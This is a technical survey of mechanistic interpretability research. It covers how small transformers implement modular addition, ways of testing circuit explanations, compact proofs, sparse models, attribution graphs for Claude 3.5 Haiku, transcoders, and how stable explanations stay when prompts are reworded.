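Modular addition works like a clock face, on which 10 plus 3 is 1. Place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$, $P$ is the modulus and the frequency $k$ is a whole number. (An ordinary clock has $P = 12$ and $k = 1$.) To add two numbers, add their angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

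Every term on the right multiplies a feature of $a$ by a feature of $b$. No sum of separate functions of $a$ and $b$ can replace these products, because the interaction in such a sum is always 0. On the 12-hour clock, let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 6. Then $\cos w(a+b)$ is 1 when the numbers are equal and −1 when they differ, so the interaction is $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later learned to add pairs it hadn't seen, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The trained network stores each number as sines and cosines at five main frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Its attention and MLP layers turn these into the sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$ for inputs $a$ and $b$. Each candidate answer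 $c$ then gets a logit close to a weighted sum of $\cos w(a+b-c)$ over the five frequencies.

Each cosine is largest when $c$ is correct, but a single frequency can barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

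### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the clock algorithm. The algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can supply because the attention weights can depend on one number while the copied vector depends on the other. When the attention weights are constant, the MLP layer receives only the average of the two embeddings. Zhong and colleagues found that a network with this constraint used a different procedure, the pizza algorithm.

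The average of two points on a circle is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

Up to sign, this vector points at half the angle of the sum, although the network has only added. The MLP layer then has to double the angle, for which an absolute value is enough, because $|\cos\theta|$ completes two cycles while $\cos\theta$ completes one. ReLU provides the absolute value, since $\text{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$. The resulting logit is

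$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This algorithm is weak on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though their sums differ. The network has to use other frequencies to resolve these cases.

Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running every input through it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how it does so. Write $\theta = w(a+b)/2$. Leaving aside a common scale, each neuron at a given frequency computes $\text{ReLU}(\cos(\theta + \phi))$, where the phase $\phi$ differs from neuron to neuron. Its weight on candidate $c$ is proportional to $\cos(wc + 2\phi)$, with an output phase almost exactly twice the input phase. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

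$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}(\cos(\theta+\phi))\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. If $a+b$ and $c$ are both 0, eight evenly spaced neurons give 0.785 and sixteen give 0.693, compared with an exact value of 0.667. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied had 512 neurons divided among four frequencies.

### Predicting an intervention

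A correct prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation when rival explanations predict something different. Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings to a single circle, which corresponds to one frequency. Under the pizza formula, the network should then fail at the differences $a-b$ that put the average of the two embeddings near the centre, whereas under the clock formula its accuracy shouldn't depend on the difference. In the network with constant attention, accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences, while in a network with ordinary attention it was the same at every difference. After the reduction, the pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

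They also compared the derivatives of each logit with respect to the two embeddings. The clock algorithm generally gives different derivatives, while the pizza algorithm gives equal ones. The average cosine similarity between the derivatives was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. The 99% similarity counts against the clock in the network with constant attention, but it adds little support for the pizza, because constant attention passes on only the sum of the embeddings and almost any algorithm that starts from that sum would have matching derivatives.

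### Sufficient and necessary parts

To test whether the named parts are sufficient, ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. To test whether they are necessary, ablate only the named parts and see whether it disappears. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measure both with ratios of the probability given to the model's original prediction:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{parts only}}}{P_{\text{full model}}}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{parts removed}}}{P_{\text{full model}}}.$$

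A perfect explanation has $F = 1$ and $C = 0$. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a small story-writing model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons has $F = 0.95$ and $C = 0.2$, so the neurons outside the circuit still give "eat" a probability of about 0.2.

When features interact, a part of a circuit can easily pass a test of necessity and fail one of sufficiency, or the reverse. Each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, while each input to an OR gate is sufficient, but neither is necessary when both are on. The parts of a circuit therefore need to be tested together. The kind of ablation also matters, and so does the size of the circuit, because the whole network passes both tests trivially.

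Nanda and colleagues ran both tests on the network that adds modulo 113:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions (a sine and a cosine per frequency) read from the MLP layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |

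Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Keeping only those directions makes it perform better than the original network. This improvement is a minor concern, because it means the explanation describes a cleaner network than the one they trained. A stricter test would compare the simplified network's outputs with the original's, including its errors.

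Tests of sufficiency and necessity show which parts matter, so a neuron that multiplies and a neuron with a threshold could both pass. The test in the last row checks how the parts combine. Nanda and colleagues replaced each of the 433 neurons with a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. But a ReLU applied to a sum of two waves can also look roughly quadratic, so this result doesn't settle whether the products come from attention or from the ReLU.

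### Matching the variables of an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* tests whether a network computes an algorithm's intermediate values. The test changes one of these values in the algorithm and the corresponding state in the network, then checks whether the outputs still agree.

Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by first computing $s = a+b$ and then adding $c$. The test goes as follows:

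1. Propose a map that identifies which part of the network's activations stores $s$.
2. Run the network on a base input, say 2, 3 and 4, and on a source input, say 10, 20 and 30.
3. Insert the source's value of $s$ into the base run, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives $30 + 4 = 34$, and compare.
5. Repeat for many pairs of inputs, and report how often the two agree.

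This is more demanding than a sufficiency test because the network has to respond correctly to mixed states it would never reach by itself.

The clock and pizza algorithms also differ in their intermediate values. In the clock algorithm, the vector that enters the MLP layer already contains the products, so all pairs with the same sum lie at one point on a circle. In the pizza algorithm, that vector is a plain sum in which $a$ and $b$ don't interact, and the pairs fill a disc.

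Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined networks of both kinds that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds, the inputs to the MLP neurons within a single frequency formed a disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. The measured disc is better evidence against the clock than their theorem, which excludes it by assuming that each neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$.

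Yip and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in networks with constant attention. Over the full logits, the clock formula fitted better than the pizza formula, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86, so someone who looked only at the outputs would have chosen the wrong algorithm. The clock formula fitted better because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which raises the correct logit on the inputs where the pizza algorithm makes it weakest.

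The two findings are consistent if both kinds of network create their products mainly at the ReLU. One could test this by replacing one frequency's component of the MLP input with the same component from a pair that has the same sum but a different $a-b$. This should change the strength of that frequency in the logits under the pizza algorithm, but change nothing under the clock algorithm.

### Proving a bound

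A proof covers every input, so it accounts for failures on inputs that nobody tested. For addition modulo 113, the simplest proof is to run the network on all $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ pairs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. A correct explanation should let us prove nearly the same accuracy with less work.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to grade explanations. A good explanation makes the proof shorter while keeping the guaranteed accuracy high. Wherever the explanation omits something, the proof has to assume that the omitted part takes its most damaging possible value, which amounts to a worst-case ablation.

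They tested the approach on a different task, which was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLP layers, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. The attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
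|---|---|---|
| Brute force, all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic, checks sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, uses the rest of the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one fact about the mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on the model's structure. If the model is right on all the related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. Checking only those sequences cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

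The last two rows require about the same computation, and the difference between them comes from knowing that some components hardly vary with one of their inputs. For example, suppose one component contributes −10 in case A and 0 in case B, while another contributes 10 in case A and 0 in case B, with a variation of up to 0.1 in either case. The total is always within 0.1 of zero. A proof that takes the worst value of each component separately combines −10 from case A with −0.1 from case B, which gives a lower bound of −10.1. If the proof first adds the second component's average in each case to the first component, the lower bound is −0.1.

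Small errors are the main obstacle to applying this kind of proof to larger networks. A hundred independent errors of 0.1, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless it can show that they partly cancel. In the models that Gross and colleagues studied, a single pair of directions accounts for nearly all of the attention scores. But when they simplified each weight matrix separately, the worst-case errors compounded so much that the bound was useless. A weak bound can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that nobody knows how to prove that the errors cancel.

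Yip and colleagues extended the method to an MLP layer. In the integral for the pizza network, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's error is limited by how far the rectangle extends from its neuron's phase. This gives one bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the computation it requires grows only with the number of neurons. For the four frequencies of the main network, the bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Because the bounds are below 1, they rule out the integral being entirely wrong, but they are 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. They also apply to only one step in the explanation and don't guarantee the network's accuracy.

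The explanation fitted many but not all of the retrained networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. The errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks. For those frequencies, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later treated compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network for both accuracy and simplicity. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that Wu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds for networks trained on group operations, which generalise modular addition, by using a more detailed explanation in a proof of the same length. That paper's own crosscoder-based proof gives no useful bound for a full language model.

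### Weight-sparse transformers

Addition networks perform one artificial task. To explain language models as completely, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so few features can interact in it.

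The models predict Python code. For each of 20 tasks with two possible completions, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. They set each activation outside the circuit to its mean. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those found in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed the necessity test as well as the sufficiency test.

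One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads or writes the residual stream) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The mark's position and type therefore interact through multiplication of the attention weight by the copied value. The circuit's four central components have 41 connections in the whole model, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so these components may have other functions too.

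A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a second head applies a threshold to the average. The same number of open brackets gives a lower average in longer text. Two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This result is more convincing than a good score on ablated inputs because it confirmed a risky prediction about normal text. It doesn't show that the ordinary models contain the same circuit.

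Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. They had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two at each layer, but describe those results as preliminary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

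Korznikov and colleagues restrict the activations instead of the weights. In each MLP layer of their model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active on a token. For 14 of 15 further prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons with $F$ of at least 0.95, and the median size was 12 neurons. They also used the model to grade tools that search for features, since its active neurons are known. They matched each neuron's true output direction to the closest direction a tool had found, and the average cosine similarity was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for an SAE. This is evidence for preferring transcoders when studying how an MLP layer computes, at least in a model built to be sparse.

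### Several explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that several explanations can fit the same network. A small exclusive OR shows how this can happen. Let

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad f = n_1 - 2n_2.$$

With inputs of 0 or 1, $f$ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. One explanation is that $n_1$ computes OR, $n_2$ computes AND, and the output is "yes" if the OR is true and the AND is false. Another is that $n_1$ counts the inputs that are on, and the network subtracts 2 from that count when both are on. If we record only whether $f$ is above 0.5, both explanations correctly predict the result of swapping either neuron's value between any two input pairs.

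A finer measurement separates the two explanations. Suppose we insert $n_1$ from the input with both on into a run with only one on. The OR is true in both cases, so under the first explanation $f$ should stay at 1. Under the second it should be 2, which is what the network gives. This kind of ambiguity can therefore be a sign that the test was too coarse, and recording the full output is an easy way to reduce it.

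Other explanations are different but compatible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both clock and pizza networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency narrows down the candidates, and together they leave one. This explains how the frequencies combine, while numerical integration explains how the neurons produce a single frequency, so both can be true.

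The objection is hardest to answer when a network has redundant parts. If two copies of a circuit can each produce the output alone, both pass a sufficiency test. A necessity test shows that neither copy is the whole explanation. But no test can single out one copy as the real mechanism, because both are real mechanisms. It is more accurate to report both, or to make a claim only about what they share.

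### Maps that can match anything

Sutter and colleagues raised the other objection in 2025, arguing that causal abstraction can match almost any network to any algorithm if the map it uses can be any nonlinear function.

Suppose that, in the network that adds three numbers, the layer under study has only stored $a$, $b$ and $c$ as points on three separate circles. We can still map its state to $s = a+b$, together with $b$ and $c$. The map is reversible, since $a = s - b$. For the base input 2, 3 and 4, inserting $s = 30$ and reversing the map changes $a$ to 27. The network then computes $27 + 3 + 4 = 34$, as the algorithm predicts. The test succeeds even though the layer has added nothing. With a similar map, it would also succeed for an algorithm that first computes $b + c$.

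In this example, the map performs the addition. Finding $a+b$ from points on circles requires the products from the start of this section, and the map computes them. This is a serious problem for studying interactions, because a flexible enough map can itself contain the interaction it is supposed to find in the network.

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't multiply, so it would find $\cos w(a+b)$ only if the network had already computed it. However, it will miss a variable that the network computes but encodes nonlinearly. It can also produce a false positive. If the layer stored three ordinary numbers instead of points on circles, $a + b$ would be a linear function of its state, and the test would pass even though the layer hadn't added $a$ and $b$.

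A nonlinear map therefore needs controls. One is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network or to a rival algorithm. If that also succeeds, the map's success on the trained network is no evidence for the proposed mechanism. Another is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. This detects maps that have memorised the answers, but not the map in the example, which works for every input. Compact proofs are a more general safeguard, because the work of computing the map counts towards the length of the proof. A complicated map that performs the network's computation itself makes the proof longer, which lowers the explanation's score.

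## Judging how much of a large model has been explained

Claims about how a large language model works vary widely in strength. The weakest describe which features combined to produce a particular word on one prompt. Stronger claims describe a mechanism that works over a stated range of inputs, such as all sums of two numbers below 100. The strongest give a full account of the model, from which one could work out what it does with any input.

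A researcher can support a claim about one prompt by intervening on the named features while the model processes that prompt, and reporting how much of the output they leave unexplained. A claim about a range of inputs requires the researcher to state the range, sample inputs from all of it and count the exceptions. Single examples can hide exceptions, as they did for the attention head that connects the pieces of years. A full account needs this kind of evidence for every behaviour, and the described parts must also reproduce the model when recombined. The explanation of the network that adds modulo 113 comes close to that standard, but nobody has published such an account of a large language model.

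### Building an attribution graph

The best-known way to explain a single prompt is an attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer and writes to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:
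$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$
JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention weights and the divisors in its normalisation steps. Treat both as constants from then on.
3. At each layer and token, compute the transcoder's error and add it back as a fixed term. The rebuilt computation now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
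4. Draw a node for each token, active feature, error and candidate output. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its input.
5. Prune the graph. Take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that those entering each node sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. Then $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$ gives each node's influence on every other through paths of any length. Keeping the nodes behind about 80% of the influence on the output cuts their number roughly tenfold.
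6. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.
7. Change the strength of a group in the original model, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The graph replaces three of the transformer's four nonlinear operations (the query-key product, the softmax and normalisation) with constants, and the fourth, the activation function, with the transcoder's thresholds. It therefore doesn't show why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. QK attribution partly fills the gap.

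Interactions in the MLP layers are represented only by the features' thresholds, which the graph's edges don't show. Suppose two features each contribute 3 to a later feature whose threshold is 5. The later feature has an activation of 6 when both are on and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 6. If the threshold were 1, the activation would be 3 with either feature alone and 6 with both, so the interaction would be zero. On a prompt where both features are on, the graph shows the same two edges of 3 whether the threshold is 5 or 1. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the threshold or running an ablation.

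### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel paths in the attribution graph. One handles the last digit. In it, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths handle the approximate size of the sum, and one leads to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the features for sums near 92 and sums ending in 5 select 95.

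The combination features in the middle are necessary because a feature's input is additive. Suppose one feature tried to detect a sum of 5 directly from separate features of the two numbers. Its input would have the form $p(x,y) = f(x) + g(y)$, so

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must also pass the threshold, although those sums are 4 and 6. The network therefore needs intermediate features that each respond to particular combinations of numbers, as an AND neuron does. A later feature can then be active for any combination that gives the same result.

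To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features. When they reversed "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if the last digit now came from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions therefore support the separation into two paths better than they support any exact account of the digits. They are also fairly lenient tests, because reversing a feature is a bigger change than removing it, and the researchers typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

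There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so a claim about addition can also be checked across that whole range. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity on all of them. When they kept only features active on at least ten sums, most of the connections between features made sense and matched the structure in the single graph. The complete data also let them correct some labels. For example, based on ordinary text, they had thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The interventions described above concern one sum, so the natural next step would be to repeat them on a random sample of the others.

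Outside arithmetic, it's harder to generalize an explanation from one prompt to many. Most pairs of features have some connection in the weights, including pairs that are never active together, so the strongest connections are often meaningless. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active removes many of these, but this weighting also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active at the same time. Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. An explanation based on one prompt's features may therefore not apply to another prompt, even when the model gives the same answer.

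### How much the graphs leave out

The hardest test of a transcoder is to replace all the MLP layers with it and run the model without the error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. Their largest transcoders had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had 30 million features.

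With the error terms added back, the graph reproduces the output exactly, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much the features explain. Two other scores measure where the influence comes from. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens.

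The replacement score falls much faster than completeness. If 80% of every node's input comes from features or tokens, completeness is 0.80. But if every path from the prompt to the output also has three steps, only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the influence reaches back to the prompt. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

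Cross-layer transcoders do better partly because their paths are shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaces all seven with features in the first layer. But if the original model does build up the signal step by step, the cross-layer graph misdescribes how the model works.

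Comparisons with interventions gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the rebuilt computation and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects diverged considerably over more layers.

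Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these are only partial explanations. One failure was on a request to write malware, which was disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

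Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku suppresses its "can't answer" features when it recognises a name. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of a Jordan prompt alone would not normally include the suppressed features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method public, states that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

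Results from 2026 are similar for open models and better on narrow tests. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explained 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on the next token for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. That figure comes from a small set of prompts for the tasks under study, so it can't be compared with the 50% on varied text.

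Errors also build up across layers in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing only the late MLP layers kept performance close to the original, but replacing every layer at every position reduced it.

### Learned features and the model's own neurons

Transcoders are worth training only if their features reveal something that the layer's neurons don't. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) checked this for 13 published transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

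These models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, $u$ and $g$. When $g$ is large, the activation function on it has little effect, and the neuron's activation is close to

$$gu = \tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big].$$

A strongly positive activation therefore goes with a large $u+g$, and a strongly negative activation goes with a very negative $u-g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, with separate input directions. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of one such unit.

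Neuron features were rare in early layers but common in late ones. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they made up 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They also causally affect model outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the contributions of features that match known arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The remaining features did badly in two tests. One compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP layer's. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, their cosine similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same value, while the remaining features alone gave about 0.05. Even 0.3 is low for a transcoder meant to replace the layer. A transcoder can predict outputs accurately and still get the Jacobian wrong, just as a staircase with very small steps stays close to a ramp but is flat almost everywhere.

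The other test was to train a second transcoder from a different random start and look for the same features. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published counts:

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Share of neuron features found again | Share of other features found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
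| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

With one training method, many of the other features had also moved surprisingly little from their random starting directions, but with another, most of the features that were ever active changed substantially.

Two runs can disagree and both describe something real, because the same computation can have several valid descriptions. But an explanation that names an unstable feature shouldn't present it as the model's own unit. The Jacobian test is also limited because a Jacobian at one state can't show interactions.

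If neurons account for much of a model's computation, researchers could build circuits from them directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Arora and colleagues did this in 2026 and found circuits that were, in some settings, as sparse and faithful as those made of learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski's own comparison had mixed results. They kept only a layer's most active neurons and corrected the result with a trained linear map. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, but the layer's output was less accurate. However, they trained the map to keep predictions close to the original, which gave the neurons an advantage. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons had lower replacement scores than one of the two kinds of transcoder tested.

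Transcoders were also clearly better than neurons at representing specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the feature that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases and looked at the text that activated it most. The feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. It therefore makes sense to start with neurons in late layers, and to use transcoders for narrow concepts after checking that their features reappear in a second training run.

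Each of the 13 transcoders covers one layer. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, features that relied more on writing to later layers resembled individual neurons less. If this holds more widely, the shorter paths in attribution graphs may come partly from connections that the original model doesn't have.

### Does the explanation survive rewording?

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) object that small changes in wording can change the explanation. In their main example, a safety auditor sees features for growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a slight rewording, the most active features concern workplace culture instead, and the auditor lets the request through.

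They tested SAEs and transcoders on five model families. In the mildest test they replaced one word with a synonym, and in the strongest they had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. Lists that share 10 of their 20 features have an index of $10/30 = 0.33$. The table gives approximate numbers of shared features for some of the average indices.

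| Dictionary | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Ladner and Althoff emphasise falls of 73% and 95% in the index, but these come from the worst layer of the worst case, the GPT-2 SAE. The averages are less dramatic, though they are also upper bounds, because a more damaging paraphrase may exist.

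Features can change even when the explanation is right. A feature for a particular word should switch off when that word is replaced. The model may also process the new sentence differently, and Ladner and Althoff point out that replacing one word with a synonym changed the underlying model's next token in 21% of cases. A fairer test would use only paraphrases that leave the prediction unchanged, and compare the change in the features with the change in the activations they describe.

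Their second argument uses formal verification. They call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to an MLP layer if its output differs from the layer's by at most $\delta$ in every coordinate, for every state in a given set. The set is a region enclosing the states that a sentence and its paraphrases produce. A verifier proves an upper bound on the largest difference, and adversarial attacks find a lower bound.

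In GPT-2, the differences were substantial at every layer and generally grew with depth. The lower limits also rose, so loose proofs can't fully explain the growth. But $\delta$ is an absolute size, and the residual stream's entries tend to grow with depth, so the same relative error would give a larger $\delta$ in later layers. The sets also include blends of states from several sentences, which actual sentences may not produce.

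Ladner and Althoff then retrained a GPT-2 SAE to reduce the worst-case difference. The proven limit on that difference fell by about 90%, and the number of active features fell by 81%, to an average of 13.9. Yet only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in place under rewording. They attribute this mainly to the model, which isn't robust to these changes either. This result makes unstable features weaker evidence of an unfaithful dictionary, because the features stayed unstable even after the dictionary became much more faithful.

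The pathogen example is still a good reason not to base a safety check on one prompt's features. A claim that a model treats all requests with the same meaning alike covers a range of inputs, so it needs testing on paraphrases. The formal method can't yet verify such a claim for a whole model. It checks each layer separately, and at the GPT-2 layer where Ladner and Althoff measured it, the set of states was about five times too small to connect the proofs.

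### Full understanding, useful parts, or neither

Researchers disagree about which of the three kinds of claim to pursue. The research orientations that Barez and colleagues distinguish include "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges methods by how much they help with tasks that stand in for safety problems.

Ameisen and colleagues share the ambitious goal. Their ideal is a description made of "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", and they say their graphs fall short because each is valid only locally. In favour of this goal, larger transcoders made fewer errors and had more interpretable features. But the features also became more specific as the transcoders grew, so a more accurate description needs more parts and may be harder to use.

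Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in 2025 for partial explanations that are useful. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, for example, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) made an attribution graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning, and trained a classifier to recognise faulty steps from properties of the graph such as its density and the number of active features.

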